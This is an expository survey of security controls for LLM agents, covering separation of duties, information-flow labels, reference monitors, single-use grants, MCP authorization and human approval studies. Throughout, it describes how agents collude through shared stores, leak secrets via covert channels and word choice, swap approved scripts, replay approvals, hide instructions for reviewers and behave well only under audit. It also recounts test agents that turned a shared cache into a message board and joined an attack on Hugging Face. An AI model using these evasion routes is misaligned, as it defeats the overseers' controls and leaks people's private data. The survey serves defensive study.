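Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system with separate parts for planning, approving, executing and auditing. In 313 test cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% of the time with the full system. Dividing the roles accounted for only part of this reduction, since the final drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from adding operating system restrictions. The full system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

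Jing doesn't consider agents that collude, but cites an industry analysis explaining that agents, unlike people, can in effect approve their own requests by sending them through one another. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that even without collusion, two AI agents give weaker protection than two people, because similar training may leave them with the same blind spots. If two people each miss one bad item in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one in a hundred, whereas two copies of a model that overlook the same items will both miss one in ten.

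If a model has a hidden aim, another copy of the model may share it. A dishonest agent could also put hidden instructions for the reviewer into the draft. The split is more reliable when the reviewer is a person or ordinary code with a fixed rule.

### Agents that pass work to each other

Giving each profile to a different agent stops agents from switching profiles, but they can still combine their authority. If an agent that sorts mail and an agent that publishes share the notes folder, together they can make mail public. This can happen even if the publishing agent is honest, because it may treat a note from the mail agent as an instruction, which would make it a confused deputy.

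Rules for passing on tokens, such as AgentCap's, don't prevent this, because the mail agent hands over no authority. It sends text, and the publishing agent uses its own token.

Agents can also pool their work without anyone telling them to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for their notes. Two of the agents each had half of one calculation. In one case, the first could work out 34 and the second 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. The instructions described the store as a place for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents.

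In one test, both agents reported the right answer in 49 of 50 groups. Another researcher built a second version of the experiment from a written description, and both agents did so in 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, the number fell to 0 of 50 in both versions. Separate stores prevented this without anyone having to know what the agents were trying to do.

When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting" from GPT-6 Astra's instructions, the number of groups in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The manager can't rely on this, because a dishonest agent can look again without being told to. In 493 of the 501 groups where an agent could see a useful entry from another, an agent read one.

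The tasks made discovery easy because an agent knew that it lacked a value called C_A, and the store contained an entry with that name. Reading the entry also doesn't show that an agent meant to cooperate. But a leak doesn't require cooperation, only that one agent writes the text and another reads it.

The shared object may be something nobody thinks of as storage. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount a July 2026 case that METR investigated. Agents in OpenAI tests were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they discovered that they shared a cache for software packages and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone calculating what those agents could do together would have missed this route unless they had listed the cache as something all the agents could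 read and write.

If the manager can't remove a channel between two agents, she can have the system limit any action one agent takes at the other's request to what both profiles allow. The publishing agent could then not post for the mail agent, because "Sort mail" doesn't allow posting. The system would have to track which requests influenced each action. The limit would also block many useful handovers. "Sort mail" and "Publish" have no permission in common, so neither agent could do anything for the other.

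## Leakage through actions that are each permitted

An agent can also leak information within a single profile. Suppose the office manager adds a fourth profile, "Arrange meetings", which lets the agent read her calendar and send proposed times to her team. One of her busy slots is a confidential job interview, so the team is allowed to learn when she is free but not why she is busy at other times. The agent needs both permissions to arrange meetings, and it can reveal the interview without exceeding either.

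To keep the calendar confidential with access control alone, the manager would have to grant access only to programs that won't leak it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access control can't identify those programs.

### Three ways to leak the interview

The simplest leak is an explicit flow, in which the agent copies private data into its output, for example by writing, "I can do slot 11, after the interview."

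In an implicit flow, private data affects what the agent does, even though the agent copies none of it. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are both free. The agent offers slot 10 when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is an interview. A colleague who knows this pattern can tell from the offer whether the busy slot is an interview.

A covert channel carries information through something nobody intended for communication. For example, the agent could answer at once on ordinary days and wait two minutes on interview days. Sabelfeld and Myers list other examples, including implicit flows, whether a program finishes, and whether it uses up shared disk space. Which channels matter depends on what an observer can see.

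In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) points out that an untrusted program could encode a customer's private data in its bill, which the program's owner has to see. He calls the bill a legitimate channel. A meeting time proposed by an AI agent is also a legitimate channel, since the agent can't arrange a meeting without sending it. Lampson notes that a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence, unlike a wrong answer from the program.

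Restricting the form of the bill, as Lampson suggests, limits how much information it can carry. If the agent may offer any one of eight free slots, each proposal can carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, more than enough to reveal whether there is an interview. Twenty proposals can carry up to 60 bits, enough to spell a twelve-letter name at 5 bits a letter.

### The branch that didn't run

*Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the statement `leak = secret` as an example of an explicit flow. A program can make the same copy without that statement. Sabelfeld and Myers use an example much like this one, in which `secret` is either 0 or 1:

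```
leak = 0
if secret == 1 then leak = 1
```

When `secret` is 1, a monitor can detect that private data caused the program to write to a public variable, and can stop it. When `secret` is 0, the second line does nothing, so the monitor has nothing to check. But anyone who sees that `leak` is still 0 learns that `secret` is 0.

A monitor can close this gap by treating everything the program produces after the test as private. This causes what Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep, in which more and more data gets a private label until the program can publish very little. A compiler can do better because it can examine both branches before the program runs. However, when a language model chooses between slots 10 and 11, the choice doesn't appear as a branch in any code, so a compiler can't examine the alternatives.

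Confidentiality depends on all the paths a program could take, not only the one it took. The standard definition, noninterference, therefore compares two runs. It requires that changing only a program's private input never changes its public output. Noninterference is hard to achieve for agents. *PACE* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls, uses a version of it as a yardstick but doesn't claim to meet it.

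### Labels in Fides

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and restricts where data with that label may go. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why methods built for ordinary programs don't transfer directly to agents. Those methods track a value from one memory location to the next, but an agent rewrites and summarises what it reads, so a private fact may appear in its output in entirely different words.

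Fides, the system that Microsoft researchers describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, deals with this by assuming the worst. Whatever the model writes gets the combined labels of everything in its conversation. One part of the label lists who may read the data. If the whole team may read item *x* but only the manager may read item *y*, then only she may read text based on both:

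readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

The other part records whether the data is trusted, and text based on any untrusted source is untrusted. Before each tool call, ordinary code can apply two rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if its label is trusted.
- A message may go out only if its label lists every recipient as a reader.

With these rules alone, an agent that opened one stranger's email could take no further consequential action. Fides therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to a tool. If the task depends on what the email says, a second model without tools can read it, much as in CaMeL, and return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no to whether the email contains a meeting request. The label records that such a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a rule can let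 the agent act on it.

The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the fixed-form answers, which few AgentDojo tasks need. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without rules and 21 times against Fides with its rules switched off. With the rules on, none succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against Fides, but the researchers excluded them after checking by hand. They didn't count attacks that altered a text without changing what the agent did, so a hidden instruction could still make the agent send an empty summary.

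They had also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that contain AgentDojo's attacks. The result is good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right, but labelling a real mailbox would be harder.

The rules also prevented many ordinary tasks:

| Tasks completed | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules on | Fides, rules off | Fides, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
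| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

On average, Fides completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent when both had to obey the rules, but about 34 points fewer than the ordinary agent with no rules. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead under the rules grew to 16 points.

Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which blocks private data from flowing directly to outsiders but doesn't prevent implicit flows, where outsiders infer the data from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent has read a confidential salary and has two public web pages stored in variables. It posts the first page if the salary is above £50,000 and the second if it isn't. Each page's label permits posting, so the rule about readers allows either choice. To prevent this leak, Fides would have to forbid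 nearly every public action after the agent had read anything private, which its designers consider too restrictive.

In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) add a check on meaning. Their system, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and intercepts every message or shared document before it goes out. Where necessary, a separate model that never sees the agent's conversation compares the text with the private records. Across their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked. FlowSeal scored 72.4% on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. But they assume that the agent is trustworthy and that only outsiders try to extract data. The comparison can catch a paraphrase, but it would find nothing in the words "slot 11" that matches an interview.

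### A condition on pairs of runs

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, use the choice between slots 10 and 11 to examine what any monitor could detect. They compare two runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | find a time for a team meeting | the same |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason for the busy slot | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
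| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

In each run, the agent reads the calendar, works out which slots are free and sends an offer. It has permission for all three steps, and the slot it offers is free, so neither run looks wrong by itself. But the two offers differ even though everything the purpose allows the agent to consider is the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the reason for the busy slot.

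To state this exactly, take a run *t* and write

- *L*(*t*) for the request and the declared purpose,
- *D*(*t*) for the part of the private data that the purpose allows to affect the output,
- *O*(*t*) for the features of the output that matter.

The agent respects its purpose if, for every two runs *t* and *t′* that it could produce,

*L*(*t*) = *L*(*t′*) and *D*(*t*) = *D*(*t′*) together imply *O*(*t*) = *O*(*t′*).

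The policy writer has to choose *D* and *O*, and Pandey and colleagues accept that this can take a lot of judgment. For the calendar, *D* is the list of free and busy slots. *O* covers the slots the agent offers, any reason it gives, the level of detail and the recipients, but not the exact wording. Runs A and B have the same *L* and *D* but a different *O*, so an agent that could produce both violates the condition.

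The condition on pairs depends only on which data affected the agent's choice, regardless of why the agent wanted them to. Tschantz and colleagues, in their account of purpose, instead ask whether an action belongs to a good plan for the stated goal, and offering slot 11 is part of a good plan for arranging a meeting.

### What one run can show

Most guards for agents watch one run at a time. Pandey and colleagues prove that if such a monitor never raises a false alarm, it never detects a violation of this condition. The proof takes four steps:

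1. Take any run and imagine an agent that can produce only that run. The only comparison is between the run and itself, and the two outputs are obviously the same. So this agent respects its purpose.
2. If a monitor flagged the run, it would be accusing an agent that had done nothing wrong. That is a false alarm.
3. A monitor that never raises false alarms therefore can't flag this run. Since the argument works for any run, it can't flag any run at all.
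4. A violation always consists of two runs. The monitor sees each one separately and flags neither, so it misses every violation.

A more intelligent monitor has the same problem, because it still can't observe the other run. Flagging run B would catch the agent that signals the interview, but it would also wrongly flag an agent that always offers slot 11.

The proof is short because it uses a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the agent writes in its reasoning, "I'll offer slot 11 so they know there's an interview." Most people would want a monitor to flag that. Under the definition, flagging it would still be a false alarm, because an agent that wrote this every time and always offered slot 11 would reveal nothing. The theorem therefore rules out a monitor that is certain, but not one that relies on good evidence. A dishonest agent can avoid leaving this evidence by not writing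 down its reason.

Language models also make random choices, which complicates the condition. An agent that tosses a coin between slots 10 and 11 can produce both runs, so it violates the condition as stated, yet its offers reveal nothing about the interview. Pandey and colleagues propose a looser test for such agents: the reason must not change the probability of any offer. Both the coin-tossing agent and the leaking agent could offer slot 11, so one run isn't enough to tell them apart.

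More runs help but never give certainty. An agent choosing by coin toss would make the offer that signals the true reason in all of ten ordinary runs and ten interview runs only about once in a million times. But an agent could offer slot 11 in 50% of ordinary runs and 51% of interview runs. An auditor would need nearly 40,000 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, although such an agent would also reveal very little with each offer.

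### Tests with judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues wrote a program that searches simple models of an agent for the shortest sequences of permitted actions that break a policy. It uses no language model, and its results agreed with an exhaustive search. They then gave the meeting leak it had found to nine language models acting as guards, in ten scenarios repeated three times each:

| What the models judged | Result out of 30 |
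|---|---|
| The leaking runs, one action at a time | eight models blocked 0; Kimi-K2.6 blocked 3 |
| Harmless runs, one action at a time | seven blocked 0; DeepSeek V4 Pro blocked 2 and Kimi-K2.6 blocked 1 |
| An agent openly forwarding data to an outsider | all nine blocked 30 |
| Both leaking runs together | eight flagged 30; Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17 |

All the models stopped the open violation every time, so they weren't simply lenient. Kimi-K2.6 blocked leaking runs about as rarely as harmless ones, so the blocks it did make probably came from caution rather than from detecting the leak. Most of the models noticed the difference at once when they saw both runs. Llama-4-Maverick's result of 17 shows that a monitor also has to be capable enough to use the second run. Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged harmless pairs, so it isn't clear how many false alarms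 such a monitor would raise.

The repetitions mainly measured whether the models were consistent, so the evidence comes from ten scenarios rather than thirty. All ten are synthetic variations on one scheduling task. Pandey and colleagues also reproduced the leak in a workflow built with LangGraph, a widely used framework for agents. The workflow's guard approved all three actions in both runs. They examined published descriptions of six existing designs, including Fides and CaMeL, without running the software, and found that none compares runs.

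A second test involved a violation that a monitor can catch within one run. An agent shared calendar information in several steps. Each step was permitted, but together they could exceed the total the user had agreed to share. With no guard, Qwen3-30B exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, there were still 20 violations, a difference small enough to be chance. A guard that kept a running total prevented all violations and blocked none of the harmless runs.

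The theorem doesn't apply here because the total is visible within a single run. The volume limits in the tight version of "Sort mail" work the same way. Another model, Gemma-4, committed no violations even without a guard, so how much a guard helps depends on the agent.

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would leak the reason for a busy slot by changing the reason while keeping the free slots the same. They found no leak in 80 runs, which puts the true rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. A first analysis had reported a leak because the software counted a word in the agent's phrasing, but the slots the agent offered were identical.

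They were right to discard that finding under their choice of *O*, which ignores wording. But an agent trying to leak information could signal through its wording, and an audit based on the same *O* would miss it. The test is also little evidence of how an agent pursuing some other purpose would behave, since nothing suggests that Claude was trying to reveal the interview. Pandey and colleagues point out that the safety in this test came from the model's behaviour, and that a different model might behave differently.

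### Catching the leak or preventing it

The theorem leaves the manager two ways to detect such leaks. She can accept false alarms, for example by blocking every proposal after the agent has read the reasons in her calendar. Fides would do this if the reasons were in the conversation and labeled as readable only by her. This would stop the leak, but it would also stop nearly all the useful proposals. She could review the blocked proposals herself, but she would see only that slot 11 is free. She knows about the interview, but not what the agent would have offered without it.

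She could instead audit the agent by running it on copies of her calendar that differ only in the reasons. This doesn't interfere with daily work, but it finds leaks only after they have become possible, and a faint leak takes many runs to detect. A dishonest agent can also behave well during audits if it recognises them, or leak only when a colleague uses an agreed phrase that the auditor never tries.

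Removing the agent's choice can prevent the leak. Lampson does this for the bill by letting the customer determine it from prices that the program's owner has published in advance. The manager could similarly require the agent to offer the earliest free slot. Ordinary code could then check each offer against the calendar, and a single run would catch an agent that offered slot 11. She would lose any judgment the agent might have used, such as avoiding a meeting just before lunch. The code could also find the earliest slot without the agent.

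Pandey and colleagues suggest another form of prevention that leaves the agent free to choose. A program removes the reasons from the calendar and gives the agent only the free and busy slots. The agent's offer can then depend on nothing except the request, the slots and its own random choices *r*:

*O* = *f*(*L*, *D*, *r*).

The reason for the busy slot isn't among these inputs, so changing it can't change the probability of any offer. This is true for every *f*, whether the agent is honest, has been hijacked or lied about its purpose. The program that prepares the slots only has to leave out the column of reasons every time, without judging why the agent wants the slots.

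The protection fails if the agent can learn the reason another way. If the agent can also read the mailbox, it may find the candidate's invitation there. Notes from an earlier run may mention the reason. Even the list of slots could reveal it if interviews are the only appointments that last 45 minutes.

An instruction to ignore the reasons would be much weaker. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) distinguishes between a prompt that describes a boundary and a filter that removes data before the model sees it. With only a prompt, safety depends on how the model responds to data it can still see. If a filter removes every copy of a secret, the model can reproduce the exact text only by guessing it. The paper's experiments used two very small models and looked for exact marker strings, so they would have missed a paraphrase. But the difference between the two methods doesn't depend on those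 experiments.

Removing the reasons also makes the agent less useful, because it can't tell that one busy slot is a coffee break the manager would happily move, or that the interview may run over into slot 10. She could run the agent twice, once with the full calendar to write private advice for her, and once with only the free and busy slots to write to the team. This follows an older technique called secure multi-execution. It requires an extra run, and the proposal to the team still can't take the reasons into account unless she changes it herself.

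In *Share No More Than the Request Requires*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) sketch a system that would prepare such views for many kinds of request. The system would release the smallest part of a person's records that suits the requester's relationship to that person, the stated purpose and the task. For example, a cardiologist checking drug interactions wouldn't receive psychiatric notes. They haven't yet tested the design, and they acknowledge that a requester may infer more from what it receives. The view would depend partly on the stated purpose, so an agent could lie to get a different one, as it could with any profile.

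This method works well for calendars because the reason for an appointment is in a separate field, which a program can delete without understanding it. It works less well for "Sort mail" because a supplier's price and a colleague's illness may appear in the same paragraph, and ordinary code can't reliably separate them.

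## Enforcing the grant

Removing the reasons from a calendar protects the manager's interview only if the agent can't open the original calendar another way. Every limit in a profile has the same weakness, so a component that the agent can't bypass has to check each action against the grant before the action takes effect.

Security engineers call the component that enforces a grant a reference monitor. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual requirements. The monitor must check every relevant access, resist tampering, and be small and well specified enough for people to analyse.

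### Five places for a check

Suppose the office agent has declared "Publish the newsletter" and wants to post the October issue. Its tool call goes through five places:

1. The model writes the call, which names the tool, the page and the text.
2. The agent framework, the program that runs the model, reads the call and finds the tool.
3. A tool gateway, a separate program in front of the tools, compares the call with the profile and attaches the website's credential.
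4. The tool runs, and the operating system controls which files and connections it can open.
5. The website checks the credential and publishes the text.

A check at any of these places could stop the post, but they meet the requirements to different degrees:

| Place | Does every action go through it? | Can the agent alter it? | Can people verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | no, it can ignore its instructions | yes, and so can any text it reads | no |
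| Agent framework | only the calls it passes on | often, if the agent can edit files or run code beside it | rarely, because it is large |
| Tool gateway | only if the tools refuse all other callers | not if it runs under a separate account | yes, if it uses a few fixed rules |
| Operating system | every file and connection on that computer | not without a flaw in the system | seldom, though seL4 has a proof |
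| Receiving service | every request to that service | no | only if its operator allows it |

A check inside the model is just an instruction, such as "get approval before any dangerous action". Jing gave that instruction to three models and had each judge 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. These figures count a request for confirmation as permission, because an agent working alone might confirm its own request. They therefore overstate the danger when a person answers. Each model's five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

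A gateway can have the same problem if it relies on a model. The one Yan (2026) built for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses Claude Sonnet 5 to sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, based on their names and descriptions, then applies the user's rule for each category. In a simulation, a rule that banned a category failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. Yan doesn't consider the classifier reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, and didn't test it on tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

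The operating system is harder to get around, but its restrictions can have gaps too. The restrictions Jing used blocked writing outside the agent's workspace on every drive, but blocked deletion only on the drive that held the workspace. In one test, a command deleted a decoy file on another drive without an error message.

The operating system and the website lack the information needed to apply the agent's profile. The operating system cannot distinguish a newsletter from a confidential email, because both are encrypted bytes on the same connection. The website receives the text but no record of the agent's profile. An organisation therefore needs the gateway to apply the profile, the operating system to block other routes, and the website to refuse requests without a valid credential.

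### Credentials, shells and open connections

An agent that can read the website's password and has a network connection can bypass the gateway by contacting the website directly, and the website will accept the request because the password is valid. The gateway should therefore keep the password from the model, as Subramanian and Sengupta propose for secret keys. It can add the password after the model has written the call and remove it from any result returned to the model. A dishonest agent can then use the password only for calls that the gateway allows.

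A shell, a tool that runs any command, can make the other limits in a profile ineffective. Removing the agent's "delete file" tool doesn't prevent deletion if the agent can type a delete command or write a short program that does the same. Inspecting the command often doesn't help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

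Jing tried fifteen ways of disguising forbidden commands, including abbreviated file names, links to protected folders, and other programming languages. A gate that checked the text of each command let through 43.6% of the disguised commands that could run.

An unrestricted network connection undermines a profile's limits in a similar way. The "Sort mail" profile has no tool for posting, but an agent with an unrestricted connection could send the mail to any website that accepts text. A profile that includes an unrestricted shell or connection therefore grants access to everything that the shell's account or the connection can reach, regardless of what else the profile specifies.

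The operating system can narrow both, for example by letting the agent's programs connect only to the gateway. Jing ran 88 commands with and without operating system restrictions. Removing the restrictions allowed 45 commands that they had blocked and blocked none that they had allowed. But the restrictions have to be set up correctly. In 2026, agents under test reached real organisations' systems because the agents' developers had misconfigured the isolation.

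### Approving a description

In Jing's system of separated duties, a component called the gate decides whether to approve the planner's actions. The planner can submit an action as a typed record with an operation, full file paths and arguments, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command. The gate applies 17 rules and allows the action, refuses it, or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, it refuses. The whole system has 1,635 lines of code, few enough for someone to read.

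An early version of the gate approved the description of an action and later checked only that the description had not changed. The description referred to a script in a file that the agent could still edit, so an agent could submit a harmless script, wait for approval, and then replace the contents. Jing tried seven variants of this trick, and two deleted a decoy file.

To fix this, the gate now computes a cryptographic hash of the exact bytes it approves, and the executor checks that hash just before running them. None of the seven variants ran after this change. In the main benchmark, the system blocked 61.3% of attacks of this general kind without the executor's check and 90.3% with it.

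Approvals also remained valid after use, so an agent permitted to run a script once could present the same approval again. The system blocked 77.8% of such replays at first, and 100% after approvals became single-use. Jing found both faults by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them. The replay fault was especially easy to overlook because a replayed approval looked like any other approved action in the results.

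The full system refused six of 54 legitimate tasks, all of which the gate had approved. The operating system blocked them because it let the agent write to fewer folders than the gate did. Matching the two lists of folders would probably allow some of these tasks.

Jing's attack rate of 7.7% comes from a simulation of how the operating system restrictions should behave. When he ran 66 of the commands on the real system, five had an effect, or 7.6%. The agreement is partly luck, because the simulation predicted a rate of only 3.0% for those 66 commands, and none of the commands it predicted would succeed were among the five that did. The overall rate is plausible, but the simulation is a poor guide to which attacks will work.

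### One form for each action

Agents can write the same tool call in many ways, which complicates fingerprinting. Listing the recipient before the subject instead of after it changes the fingerprint but not the email. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) therefore converts each call to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing it, before fingerprinting it. In the paper's example, one call lists its fields in a different order, and another has a stray space and an empty extra field. After conversion, both have the same bytes as the original call, and so the same fingerprint *h*.

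A fixed function then makes the decision

*d* = *D*(*A*, *P*, *S*),

where *A* is the canonical action, *P* is the policy and *S* is the current state of the system. The same three inputs always give the same decision, so an auditor can repeat it later. If the decision is to allow the action, Faramesh signs a pass that contains *h*, and the tool runs only if the pass matches the call. If the policy is missing or a component fails, Faramesh doesn't let the action run.

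In Fatmi's tests on one computer, all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, and a million copies of one request never caused a second execution. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. Fatmi works for the company that develops Faramesh. Every tool in his tests required a pass, so an organisation would have to modify or wrap its own tools to get the same protection.

His reported coverage of 99.93% also conflicts with his report of no bypass attempts, because he defines coverage so that anything below 100% means some actions ran without a valid pass. He attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced during the test.

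Someone also has to decide which differences a canonical form may ignore. A stray space is harmless in an email but can change what a program does. If each fingerprint works only once, a second genuine £50 refund to the same customer needs an order number or similar detail to distinguish it from the first.

Fatmi deliberately leaves the correctness of the agent's intent out of scope. Faramesh can ensure that the refund issued is the one the policy allowed, but it treats an honest refund and a fraudulent one alike if the calls are identical.

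### A grant that works once

An approval can be right at 9:00 and wrong at 9:05, because the manager has changed the policy or a required document has expired. Wu and colleagues propose a specification called EBL-Core that separates the decision to allow an action from the authority to carry it out:

1. The agent proposes an action *x* with every value filled in, such as a payee and an amount. A plan to "pay the supplier" is not enough.
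2. A root policy and an everyday policy must both permit *x*. Each can require evidence, and the everyday policy can't remove the root policy's requirements. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence leads to refusal.
3. A contract records the decision and fingerprints of everything it relied on. The contract itself gives no access.
4. If the decision was positive, the system can issue a grant *g* for *x* alone.
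5. When the agent tries to use *g* for an action *x′* at time *t*, the system checks everything again.

The last step succeeds only if

id(*x′*) = id(*x*), state(*g*) = issued, and *t* ∈ [*t*₀, *t*₁],

where id is the fingerprint and *t*₀ and *t*₁ are the start and end of the grant's validity. The policy versions and the evidence must also be the same as before, and the evidence must still be valid. A successful use changes the grant's state to "consumed". The other possible end states are "expired" and "revoked", and no grant ever returns to "issued".

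The system must make the final check, update the grant's state and carry out the action as one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of a request could both pass the check before either used up the grant. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in every trial.

Their test kept the grants in one program's memory and used a harmless effect in place of a real action. A real payment happens in a bank's system, which the organisation can't easily update in the same step as its own records. If the organisation marks the grant as used and the connection then drops, it may not know whether the payment went through. If it pays first and fails to record the payment, a second attempt could pay twice. Banks can help by accepting a unique number with each payment and ignoring later requests with the same number.

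Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, acknowledge that EBL-Core doesn't establish that the evidence is true, that every route to the effect requires a grant, that the tool does what the grant describes, or that the result is what anyone wanted. It also doesn't establish that the recorded request reflects a person's real intent. The request has a field for its purpose, but the system only checks that the action fits the request. If an agent gets a false purpose into the approved request, all the later fingerprints will still match.

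### Time limits, totals and logs

Unlike revocation, expiry works even if nobody notices a problem. A revocation can also arrive at the same moment as an attempt to use the grant. EBL-Core applies whichever comes first, and the grant ended in a valid state in all 100 trials of this race.

A budget needs the same indivisible check as a single-use grant. If the agent has spent *s* of a limit *L*, a payment of *a* may go ahead only if

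*s* + *a* ≤ *L*,

and the system must add *a* to *s* before it considers another payment. With £100 left, two simultaneous payments of £80 could otherwise both pass. The gateway has to keep the total across all the agent's runs and sub-agents. If each run had its own total, the agent could get a new budget by restarting.

Logs can lose records that enforcement depends on. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at once, it silently lost 9.66% of the records, and with eight programs it lost 31.32%. Such losses are bad for an auditor, and worse if the system also checks the log to see whether an approval has been used. Making the programs take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

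### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026 revision) adapts OAuth for tool servers that agents contact over the web. The client, the part of the agent's software that connects to a server, must name the server it wants a token for and send the token with every request.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that a server must reject any token issued for a different server. It also recommends short-lived tokens, since requests made with a stolen token look legitimate.

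If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token instead of forwarding the one it received. This stops a token for one service from working at another, but the second service then acts on the server's authority instead of the agent's. An attacker might therefore trick the server into misusing its authority, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The specification describes one such attack and requires some servers that relay requests to get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

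The protocol leaves out much of what a profile needs:

- Authorization is optional.
- Tools that run on the user's own computer and communicate through standard input and output shouldn't follow the specification. They take credentials from their environment, which an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to read.
- The specification doesn't cover how the authorization server is implemented, so an organisation has to decide for itself who gets which access.
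- Tokens carry scopes such as `files:write`. A server may take a call's arguments into account, but the specification doesn't require limits on the file, recipient or amount.

The requests it describes don't include a purpose either, so the protocol alone can't hold an agent to a profile.

A client's access also tends to grow. If its token lacks a scope that a call needs, the client should request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it has requested before. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, welcomes this as support for long-running tasks that need more privileges along the way. But an office agent that sorts mail and then publishes could end up with one token that covers both jobs. To keep the jobs apart, the manager would have to give each profile its own authorization.

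### Asking a person

When the rules don't settle whether to allow a call, the system often asks the user. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how well people answer. In one example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and only the file's history shows that it contains raw invoice rows.

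Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

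Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. With each screen, volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps. They had good reason to be suspicious, because every second request was unsafe. A manager whose agent has behaved well for months would probably check less carefully.

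Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these seven. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about. Overall, this group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on every action.

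Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone accepted a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which the task didn't include but many travellers would appreciate. The participants also had no real money or messages at risk. Even so, the results are discouraging for anyone who hopes people will set firm rules in advance, because most participants put off the decision and then agreed.

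Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Agent Do It?* that how closely software practitioners check an agent depends on factors such as trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals, which may only reflect fatigue, as a lasting preference. Some users stop reading altogether. Of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval.

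The fourth screen in Hossain and colleagues' study takes its facts from a monitor that records the agent's calls and tracks which files came from which data. The screen never uses the agent's account, so a false explanation can't change what the user reads. In a separate test without users, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions by itself, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. The tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that code should make the decision when it can recognise the violation. Users are unlikely to catch violations that the monitor misses, because the screen won't show them.
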